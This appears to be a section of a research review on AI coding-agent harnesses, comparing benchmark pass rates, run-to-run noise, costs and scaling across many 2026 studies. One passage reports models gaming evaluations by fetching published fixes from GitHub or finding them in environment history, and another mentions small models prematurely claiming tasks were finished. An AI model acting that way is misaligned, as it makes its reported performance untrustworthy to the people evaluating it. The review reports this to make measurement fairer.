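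The strongest results come from a much larger model. DeepSeek (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights in its main network, in eight harness configurations. On DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark, scores ranged from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-swe-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they ranged from 84.1% in Codex to 90.6% in the simplest mode of DeepSeek's own harness. The 8.7-point difference on DeepSWE is large enough to matter to a customer, but neither benchmark showed a collapse like SWE-Lego's.

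DeepSeek says that the model's abilities transfer well across harnesses, but most of the harnesses it tested were ones the model had trained in. Its account of reinforcement learning names several versions of Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and its own harness in more than one mode, among others. It does not name Codex or mini-swe-agent, although the list may be incomplete. If the model did not train in either, one unseen harness gave the best score on DeepSWE and the other nearly the worst.

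### Why some models adapt and others fail

The models that adapted best differ from those that failed in training method, number of training harnesses, and size. Researchers have tested the effects of the first two to some extent but have hardly tested the effect of size.

Lee and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B in one harness at a time. On MedAgentBench, training in the benchmark's own harness raised the score there from 36.1% to 59.8%. The score in an XML harness also rose, from 50.1% to 57.2%, but the score with native calls barely changed, going from 24.3% to 25.1%. Imitation training in the benchmark's harness raised the score there only to 45.8% and lowered the score with native calls to 18.6%. A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts and so changes its habits less, while imitation trains it to reproduce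 another model's text in one format. No experiment here isolates that mechanism.

The comparison also favoured reinforcement learning in two ways. During imitation, Lee and colleagues trained the model to predict the harness's replies as well as its own output, which could tie it more closely to one harness. Peng and colleagues left those replies out of the training and still saw large losses, so this can't be the whole explanation. More importantly, nobody tried reinforcement learning in the cases where imitation did the most harm, such as native calls on BFCLv3, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the worst collapses. Reinforcement learning doesn't protect a model in general either, since Meta's experiments with text environments found that practice in one environment usually lowered scores in the others.

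The evidence on variety is more direct, because Lee and colleagues changed the number of harnesses and kept the method the same. Training in three harnesses prevented the collapses that training in one had caused, but it did not guarantee an improvement in a new harness. The results for Nex-N1 suggest the same limit. Its developers trained it on trajectories in many formats, and it did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but it solved only 15.6% of problems in mini-swe-agent.

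Training a model in several harnesses first may let a developer specialise it in one later without much loss in the others. Lee and colleagues trained their model by imitation in three harnesses, then by reinforcement learning in Terminus-2 alone. During the second stage, its score on MedAgentBench rose from 27.3% to 53.1% in Terminus-2, and from 56.4% to 66.9% with native calls, which that stage did not include.

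Scale could be the explanation, but this has not been tested. DeepSeek's model is many times larger than any of the others, but it also had far more reinforcement learning in a wider range of harnesses. Measuring the effect of size would require training small and large models on the same trajectories and testing them all in a harness that none had seen.

### Custom tools for an off-the-shelf model

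Custom tools are likely to work best when they resemble the tools the model was trained on, or when its training was varied enough for it to handle unfamiliar ones. A customer who doesn't change the model's weights can't cause the damage described here, but still inherits whatever habits the model's developer trained into it. Those habits are hard to discover in closed models.

The refund shop can reduce the risk by staying close to common practice. It can register process_refund through the provider's native tool-call format instead of inventing its own syntax, and give the tool ordinary field names such as "amount" and "order number". If the shop has to use an older payment system with an odd command format, the harness can translate an ordinary call into that format, so the model never has to learn it. (A company with access to the weights could also train an adapter to fit the model to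 its harness.)

Harness rehearsal could also be an easy way to diagnose failures, although Lee and colleagues used it only for training. Suppose the agent keeps failing on the cracked kettle. The shop can rerun the case in a copy of its systems and tell the model exactly what to do: verify the customer's identity, refund $59 and send the confirmation. If the refund now goes through, the model can use the tools, and the shop should look at how it explains its policy and the voucher. If the call still fails, the shop should change the tool or its description, because clearer refund rules won't help.

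## How much does changing the harness change the results?

Switching a capable model from one well-made harness to another usually changes the pass rate by only a few points, about as much as running the same harness twice. Some model and harness pairings do much worse than others, but the better of two harnesses for one model can be the worse one for another. Harnesses often differ more in cost than in pass rate.

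### Spreads of more than 20 points

In two benchmarks from mid-2026, the harness appeared to matter almost as much as the model. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran six harnesses with the same pool of models and found a difference of 23.8 points between the best and worst harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran five harnesses with a single model on bug reports from real software projects and found a spread of 27.4 points. Changing the model on that same benchmark shifted scores by 29.4 points, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026).

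Spreads like these reflect both a harness's design and other factors, such as how well the researchers connected it to the benchmark. In Claw-SWE-Bench, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that passes tasks in and solutions out) and 73.4% with a full one. For a revised version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues ran this test with OpenClaw, which scored 19.3% and 71.2%. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a format in which line numbers and surrounding code must match the original file. The grading software could not apply 69% of these patches. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then generated the patch from them. Most of the 52-point gap therefore reflects the model's difficulty with the patch format rather than OpenClaw's design.

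A single weak harness can also account for much of a spread. The revised Claw-SWE-Bench covers seven harnesses and three models, with three runs of every combination on 350 tasks. The best and worst harness are 10.2 points apart with two of the models and 24.3 points apart with the third, Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent came last with all three. Without GenericAgent and a variant built from it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points. (GenericAgent was also the cheapest harness with every model, so some customers might still choose it.)

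The revised Harness-Bench shows something similar with seven harnesses, ten models and 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness is 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, it is 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. This is partly because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read the files through Goose's command line. Averaged over all models, the five best harnesses scored between 65.3 and 66.3.

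Leaderboard scores for the same model also vary widely between harnesses. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. Such entries may also differ in time limits, token budgets and reasoning settings.

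### How much a score varies on its own

Part of every one of these spreads is due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. They ran each setup ten times without changing anything, and the gap between a setup's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when they set the models to make the most predictable choices.

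Much of this variation comes from tasks at the edge of what a model can do. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases under identical conditions. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 only some of the time.

The more harnesses a study compares, the larger the gap between the best and worst scores that chance alone produces. If seven equally good harnesses each ran once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their best and worst scores would still differ by about 4 points on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once, so noise probably accounts for some of the 5.0 to 9.5 point gaps they found. But some of the difference must be real, because the Nanobot harness came last with six of the ten models.

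Repeating runs reduces the noise slowly, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured in one experiment how much results vary between harnesses and between identical runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated most of the combinations with nothing changed. mini-SWE-agent has only a command line and never compacts the conversation, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, much longer instructions, and automatic compaction.

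The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set contains the 45 hardest usable tasks, which annotators expected to take more than an hour each. The table shows how many tasks each agent passed in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
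| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each of the three harnesses scores highest with some models. Averaged over all seven models, their scores are within 1.5 points of one another, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

Liu and Han also measured the share of tasks that changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. The median was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap, and 26% for a model swap. After a harness swap, a model edited about the same files as after a rerun, while a different model more often edited other files.

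A harness that is reliably better at certain tasks should win them again in a second run. Liu and Han tested this with the two Qwen models and found 12 cases in which two harnesses had different results on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would give.

Equal numbers of changed outcomes do not prove that two harnesses are equally good. If 9% of tasks changed in one harness's favour and 4% in the other's, the total would still be 13%, but the pass rates would differ by 5 points. Liu and Han ran four of the models on 447 further tasks to measure such differences.

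| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The average difference is therefore very probably under 2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. For any one model, the results rule out only a difference of more than 5 points.

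The largest effects both involve OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because it limits a single response to about 32,000 tokens. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Those failures amount to 7.4 points, nearly the whole gap, though the model might have failed some of the tasks anyway. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be chance.

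With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. The evidence for this lead is weaker, because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Across both sets combined, OpenCode led by about 3 points.

Results for the same model also show that a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Taken alone, the second run would have suggested a harness effect, but with both runs combined the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

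Liu and Han had to cut the agents off from the internet to keep the comparison fair. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). They passed 96% of those attempts, compared with 71% of the attempts in which they never used the network. The Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all the results from these early runs. With web access, a harness with a better web tool could have scored higher just by making the fix easier to find.

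Even without web access, a model may be able to find the answer in its test environment. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their environments still contained the project's later history, including the fix. When they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, more than many reported differences between harnesses.

### Why 45 tasks cannot settle a difference of a few points

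When two harnesses are compared, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails count in favour of either. If results differ on 13% of tasks, a set of 45 includes about 6 such tasks.

If the two harnesses are equally good, each of the 6 tasks is a coin toss. A 4–2 split gives one harness a lead of 2 tasks out of 45, or 4.4 points, but chance produces a split at least this uneven 69% of the time, so the lead is almost no evidence that one harness is better. A 5–1 split is a lead of 8.9 points, and chance produces one at least as uneven 22% of the time. Only a 6–0 split, a lead of 13 points, passes the usual 5% significance threshold, since its probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

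With 445 tasks, about 58 results differ. Chance differences tend to cancel out, and a lead of about 16 tasks, or 3.6 points, is statistically significant. For a study to detect a real difference four times out of five, the difference must be larger, about 5 points by Liu and Han's calculation. By the same calculation, no difference of any size could be detected that reliably with 45 tasks.

### Do other comparisons agree?

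Four other comparisons mostly found small differences in pass rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. They ran each combination only once, and the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18, so even that gap may be noise.

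Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then tested three open-weight models on the 642 that remained.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

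The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. The model and harness shares are low partly because the scores are so close to 100% that a better model or harness could add little. The differences look larger as failure rates. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of tasks in Pi and 2.3% in OpenCode, a difference that would matter to a company running thousands of jobs a day.

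*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of professional work. Liu and Han report that scores on it spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. The range of twelve scores tends to be wider than the range of five, by a factor of about 1.4 if they vary in the same way. After adjusting for that, the models still differ about 2.4 times as much as the harnesses. Most of these scores come from single runs.

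In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether coding products beat its own general-purpose harnesses. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple loop. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 in Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

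METR's tests may understate what Claude Code and Codex can do, because both products were designed for programmers who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, but there was no user to respond. METR also had to modify both products slightly to run them. In a further test, METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed.

### When only the cost changes

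In Liu and Han's experiment, changing the harness affected cost much more than the pass rate for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much per attempt as OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference well within noise. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

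Claude Code uses more input than mini-SWE-agent partly because it resends more fixed text at every step. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took about 88 steps per task and sent 16,600 tokens of fixed text at each one, for a total of almost 1.5 million tokens. mini-SWE-agent took about 80 steps, and its fixed text totaled only about 66,000 tokens. The extra fixed text accounts for roughly half of the difference in input. Most of the rest comes from the longer conversation history that Claude Code keeps.

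A light harness isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Its history grew with every step, so it used the most tokens of the three harnesses. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That figure is doubtful, because Goose's count comes from a different measure. Goose's count averages about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is less than the fixed text that even mini-SWE-agent sends with every step. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which report tokens in the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

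Other studies also found that some harnesses used far more tokens or money without a matching gain in results. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored 1.5 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi but used twice as many tokens per solved task. *A^2E* (2026) reports similar success rates across harnesses on a web-search benchmark, although token use varied almost tenfold. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks (24.8% versus 31.0%).

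### When the pass rate changes

The clearest gains come when a harness removes something that would otherwise stop the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a window of only 20,480 tokens. In the basic version of the harness, the conversation grew until it filled the window, and then the attempt ended. The improved version differed in three ways:

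- Once the input reached half the window, it shortened old tool results. It kept the beginning and end of each one, and left the latest four whole.
- If the model repeated a failing command or kept reading without making an edit, it told the model to try something else.
- It corrected or blocked a few predictable errors in commands.

The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the average share of failing tests that the agent repaired rose from 28% to 49%. The same changes also helped three other models without retuning. With a context window of 262,144 tokens, however, the changes made almost no difference on these tasks. The basic version was also easy to beat, since many ordinary harnesses already compact long conversations. Lewis tested the three changes only together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

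Even when a conversation overflows the context window, better context management may not be enough to solve the task. In one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts exceeded the window. Claude Code or OpenCode solved only three of those tasks.

The harness can also strongly affect frontier models' results on long, hard tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with up to eight hours per task. The table shows three of the models. "Own harness" means Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT.

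| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |

Claude beat GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in Pi. Li and colleagues did not compare these changes with the variation between reruns, but Claude's fall from 36 solved tasks in OpenHands to 19 in Pi is hard to attribute to chance. Even if Claude solved none of the same tasks in both harnesses, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, and any overlap would make it less likely. GPT's gain of seven tasks could be chance.

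The trajectories point to specific causes. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 attempts in Pi on this and another benchmark got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT usually set its own limits, which may be why it did well in Pi. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 48 attempts where Kimi kept sending an edit command without the required text.

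Results outside programming are mixed. Liu and Han found differences of less than 2 points on spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, reports a median spread of 8.6 points across five harnesses with the same model. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed within 1 point across four harnesses. (The next section asks whether stronger models depend less on the harness.)

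Changing the harness sometimes has little effect on score or cost. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Liu and Han's larger set, the three harnesses scored within 2 points of one another, and their costs per attempt were within 3%. Small differences are most likely when the model can already use the tools, the work fits in the context window, and no limit cuts an attempt short.

Matching the harness to the model seems to help most when a job must be completely finished. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with the best single harness for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points but left the average score almost unchanged. The refund shop would probably gain more from first reading its agent's failed trajectories than from trying another harness right away. A few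 dozen cases may be enough to find cut-off responses, calls to tools that don't exist or commands that never return, but they would be far too few to compare two pass rates.

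## Do stronger models need less harness?

Stronger models need less of the harness that controls how they work, such as search procedures, fixed stages and teams of agents. They still need the parts that let them run code, look up data and move money, and even a strong model can do badly in a harness that doesn't suit it. The best evidence comes from machine-learning tasks where, with every model except the weakest, one agent with simple tools matched or beat four more elaborate systems.

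### The absorption claim

McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that training keeps moving the harness's functions into models' weights, and that engineers then delete the parts they no longer need. In October 2022, models needed a prompting method called ReAct to make them reason, act, read the result and repeat. In early 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave models full control of long tasks, which those models were not reliable enough to handle. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The coding tools that followed kept a person in charge of each change. By February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, models were reliable enough to run the loop themselves within set permissions.

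Agentic training is the likely cause. A model that has practised planning, running code and fixing errors over many turns doesn't need a harness to prompt each of those steps. OpenAI's o3 learned to check the programs it wrote for contests, which replaced part of a hand-built strategy. Anthropic's engineer could drop the stages from the game-building harness once Claude Opus 4.6 was available.

People who argue that stronger models need less harness often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that the general methods of search and learning eventually beat systems built on human knowledge of a problem, because these methods keep improving as computing power grows. On this view, better-trained models will overtake hand-designed workflows, which encode human knowledge. The analogy is loose, though, because many elaborate harnesses consist largely of search, which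 Sutton favours.

Older scores on SWE-bench Verified fit the claim that stronger models need less harness. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent, which let the model choose its own steps, and 38.8% in Agentless, which took it through a fixed sequence of finding the bug, repairing it and checking the result. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 74.2% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in its developer's harness. But these scores come from different groups under different conditions.

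### From a chat window to a 24-hour session

A controlled test has to keep the model fixed and add the harness piece by piece. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) did this with MLE-bench, a set of past competitions on the website Kaggle to build the most accurate predictive model. In one task, the agent has to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. The medal rate is the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human entrants.

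Every agent had one graphics processor, and the model was usually GLM 5.2, whose weights are open. The researchers compared these arrangements:

1. **Chat.** The model reads a summary of the data and writes a complete program. The harness runs it and sends back any error message.
2. **Coding agent.** The model can read and write files, run code and see the results. It has six hours to produce one submission.
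3. **Search.** The harness runs a series of such sessions over 24 hours, and a fixed rule decides which earlier solution, if any, the next session builds on.
4. **Single long session.** One agent works for 24 hours and decides for itself what to try. If it stops early, the harness tells it to continue.
5. **Several agents.** The agent can delegate work to subagents, or three agents work side by side.

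Moving from chat to a coding agent made by far the largest difference, and even the fairly small Gemma 4 31B benefited. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing from this change, while the final versions, which had more training as coding agents, clearly improved. This suggests that a model needs agentic training to make good use of files and a command line, though Brilliantov and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

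The choice of search rule made no significant difference. The four rules were to continue from the latest solution, continue from the best one, balance promising solutions against neglected ones, or start afresh each time. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6), where the percentile is the share of human entrants the agent beat. The intervals for medal rates include differences of more than 10 points, so the rules may not be equally good.

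The single long session won medals in 59.4% of attempts, 7 to 12 percentage points more than the search versions. But it also had tools the search versions lacked, which let it check the remaining time and hardware use and run jobs in the background. Without those tools, its medal rate fell to 50.6%, about level with the search versions. The extra tools may therefore be as good an explanation for its lead as the agent's freedom.

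Removing only the background jobs did no harm, so the tool for checking time and hardware seems to have mattered more. Automatic reminders of the time, however, cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%. LangChain had put similar warnings in its improved harness but did not measure their effect separately.

### Adding more agents

Brilliantov and colleagues tested teams of agents on 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty. The table shows how often each system's chosen submission would have won a medal, and how often its best submission would have.

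| Arrangement | Chosen submission | Best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Only the last arrangement was significantly worse than one agent. Its best submissions were only 7 points behind, so most of its 22-point loss came from picking the wrong submission. When each agent designs its own accuracy test, the scores are hard to compare, which would make choosing difficult, but that doesn't explain why exchanging messages made the choice so much worse.

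The three agents also had to share one processor, so the result is weak evidence about teams with more hardware. In a 12-hour version of the test with time reminders, three communicating agents scored 35.1% and one agent scored 40.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The 22-point loss may therefore be unusually large, but neither test showed a benefit from adding agents.

### One session against four specialised harnesses

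Brilliantov and colleagues then compared their single-session agent, Malena, with four published harnesses for machine-learning work. MLEvolve uses separate model calls to build a tree of candidate programs. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and assigns agents to test them. AiScientist uses subagents and shared logs, and ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers, optionally in parallel. All five systems had the same hardware and 24 hours for each of 30 tasks. The table gives their medal rates.

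| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat all four harnesses by a statistically significant margin. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, two harnesses scored slightly higher than Malena, but the differences could be chance. With Gemma, MLEvolve's lead in medals could also be chance, but its lead of 10.5 percentile points was significant. A weak model may well do better when the harness manages the search.

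The evidence that stronger models need less harness comes mainly from Gemma. Among the other three models, Malena's advantage over Arbor does not grow steadily with the model's own results. Malena beat Arbor by 17 points with GLM 5.2, but the two tied on medals with Kimi K3.

Malena is also the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it better than the other harnesses, although they repaired several faults in them and tested alternative settings. In one test, with DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten tasks, MLEvolve's medal rate was zero at the highest reasoning setting and 25% at the medium one, because shorter reasoning let it try more than three times as many programs. The table uses the medium setting.

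The agents might also have remembered published Kaggle solutions, but the researchers found no sign of copying when they compared the code. They got similar results on NatureBench, which asks agents to beat published results from recent scientific papers. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published results on 21.7% of tasks, compared with 17.5% for AiScientist and 10.8% for MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist each beat them on about 27% of tasks.

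Malena's recorded work suggests how a model can do without an imposed search. On the whale task, it settled on a two-part program early and spent most of the run improving individual parts, reusing its own code and trained models. With GLM 5.2, this simpler approach cost an estimated $12.12 per run in model fees, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because Malena kept resending one ever-longer conversation. Renting the processor for 24 hours cost $24 to $85 in either case.

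### More harness for the same model

Harnesses also grow over time without necessarily getting better. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, with one unchanged model. Each release attempted each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The pass rate averaged 30.5%, with no significant trend across releases. Tokens per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, resending the longer text each time.

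Pass rates for individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%. The two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks, which implies that the pass rates of 35 equally good releases would still span roughly 10 points by chance. Some releases were therefore probably better than others, but later releases were not reliably better than earlier ones.

This study used the same model throughout, so it cannot show whether a stronger model would need less harness. The Qwen Code team may also have designed later releases for newer models, or added features that users wanted but the benchmark doesn't measure. The study does show that developers can't assume a more elaborate harness will get more out of a given model.

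### Smaller models lose more in a plain harness

Comparing large and small models from the same family gives a more direct test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. The largest model scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus-2, the mini version 50.7% and 38.3%, and the nano version 52.1% and 37.4%. In Codex the three scored within four points of each other, so the fuller harness made up for most of the difference in size. The older GPT-5 had a gap of 25 points between the two harnesses.

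Across companies, the pattern is weaker. Ramp, which sells financial software, ran coding agents in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), a blog post, compares the change in each model's pass rate with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. The table shows the three models that lost most and the three that lost least, out of 13.

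| Model | Index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The index accounts for about 30% of the variation among the 13 models, a relationship just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra scored twice as high on the index as GPT-6 Luna but lost as much. Muse Wonder scored almost the same as Terra and lost hardly anything. The two Claude models lost little or nothing, while the two GPT models lost almost 10 points each. How closely a developer's training follows its own harness may therefore matter as much as the model's strength.

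The effect is much larger for models small enough to run on a laptop. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for such models that checks the agent's files and rejects its claim to be finished if something is missing. A version of Gemma 4 with two billion weights scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. In 53 of its 54 attempts in those other harnesses, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes.

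Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, and the rival harnesses were built mainly for large models. A separate experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Switching off five of the six completion checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on tasks not used in the design. Adding the same requirements to the prompt did not make up for the missing checks. A larger model is more likely to detect a missing file on its own.

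### Strong models in unsuitable harnesses

Some strong models still depend heavily on the choice of harness. *PolyWorkBench* has 67 workplace tasks, such as reviewing contracts and pricing goods for export, with material in ten languages and partial credit for incomplete work. Claude Opus 4.8's score varied by 22.5 points depending on the harness. It scored highest with Claude Code and lowest with Codex, with Hermes (80.5%) and OpenClaw (77.8%) in between. GLM-5.1's scores hardly varied.

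Model strength doesn't explain how much scores vary across harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score of all and the widest spread, while GPT-5.5, another strong model, varied by only 4.3 points. These figures are based on the best of three runs. When the evaluators instead took the best of three attempts at each task, Opus's spread shrank to 14.1 points. In the less suitable harnesses, Opus could often do a task but did so less consistently.

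These results are consistent with the claim that stronger models need less harness, because Codex and Claude Code are both full products with their own tools and instructions, not simply smaller and larger versions of the same harness. A model may need little guidance and still work badly with unfamiliar tools. In Ramp's test, Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better with a bare command line than in its own harness, so a simple harness may suit a strong model better than an elaborate one built for a different model.

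*How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. The size of each gain depends on which harnesses and models are compared, and the analysis doesn't show whether the best harness is an elaborate one.

### Why calling a model repeatedly can help

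If training can replace parts of a harness, it might in principle replace all of them. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this as follows:

1. They put a small model in a harness that called it many times and could abandon unpromising solutions.
2. They recorded the calls and answers.
3. They trained a second model on those records, so that it would carry out the whole search itself in one continuous output.
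4. They compared the second model, without a harness, with the first model in its harness.

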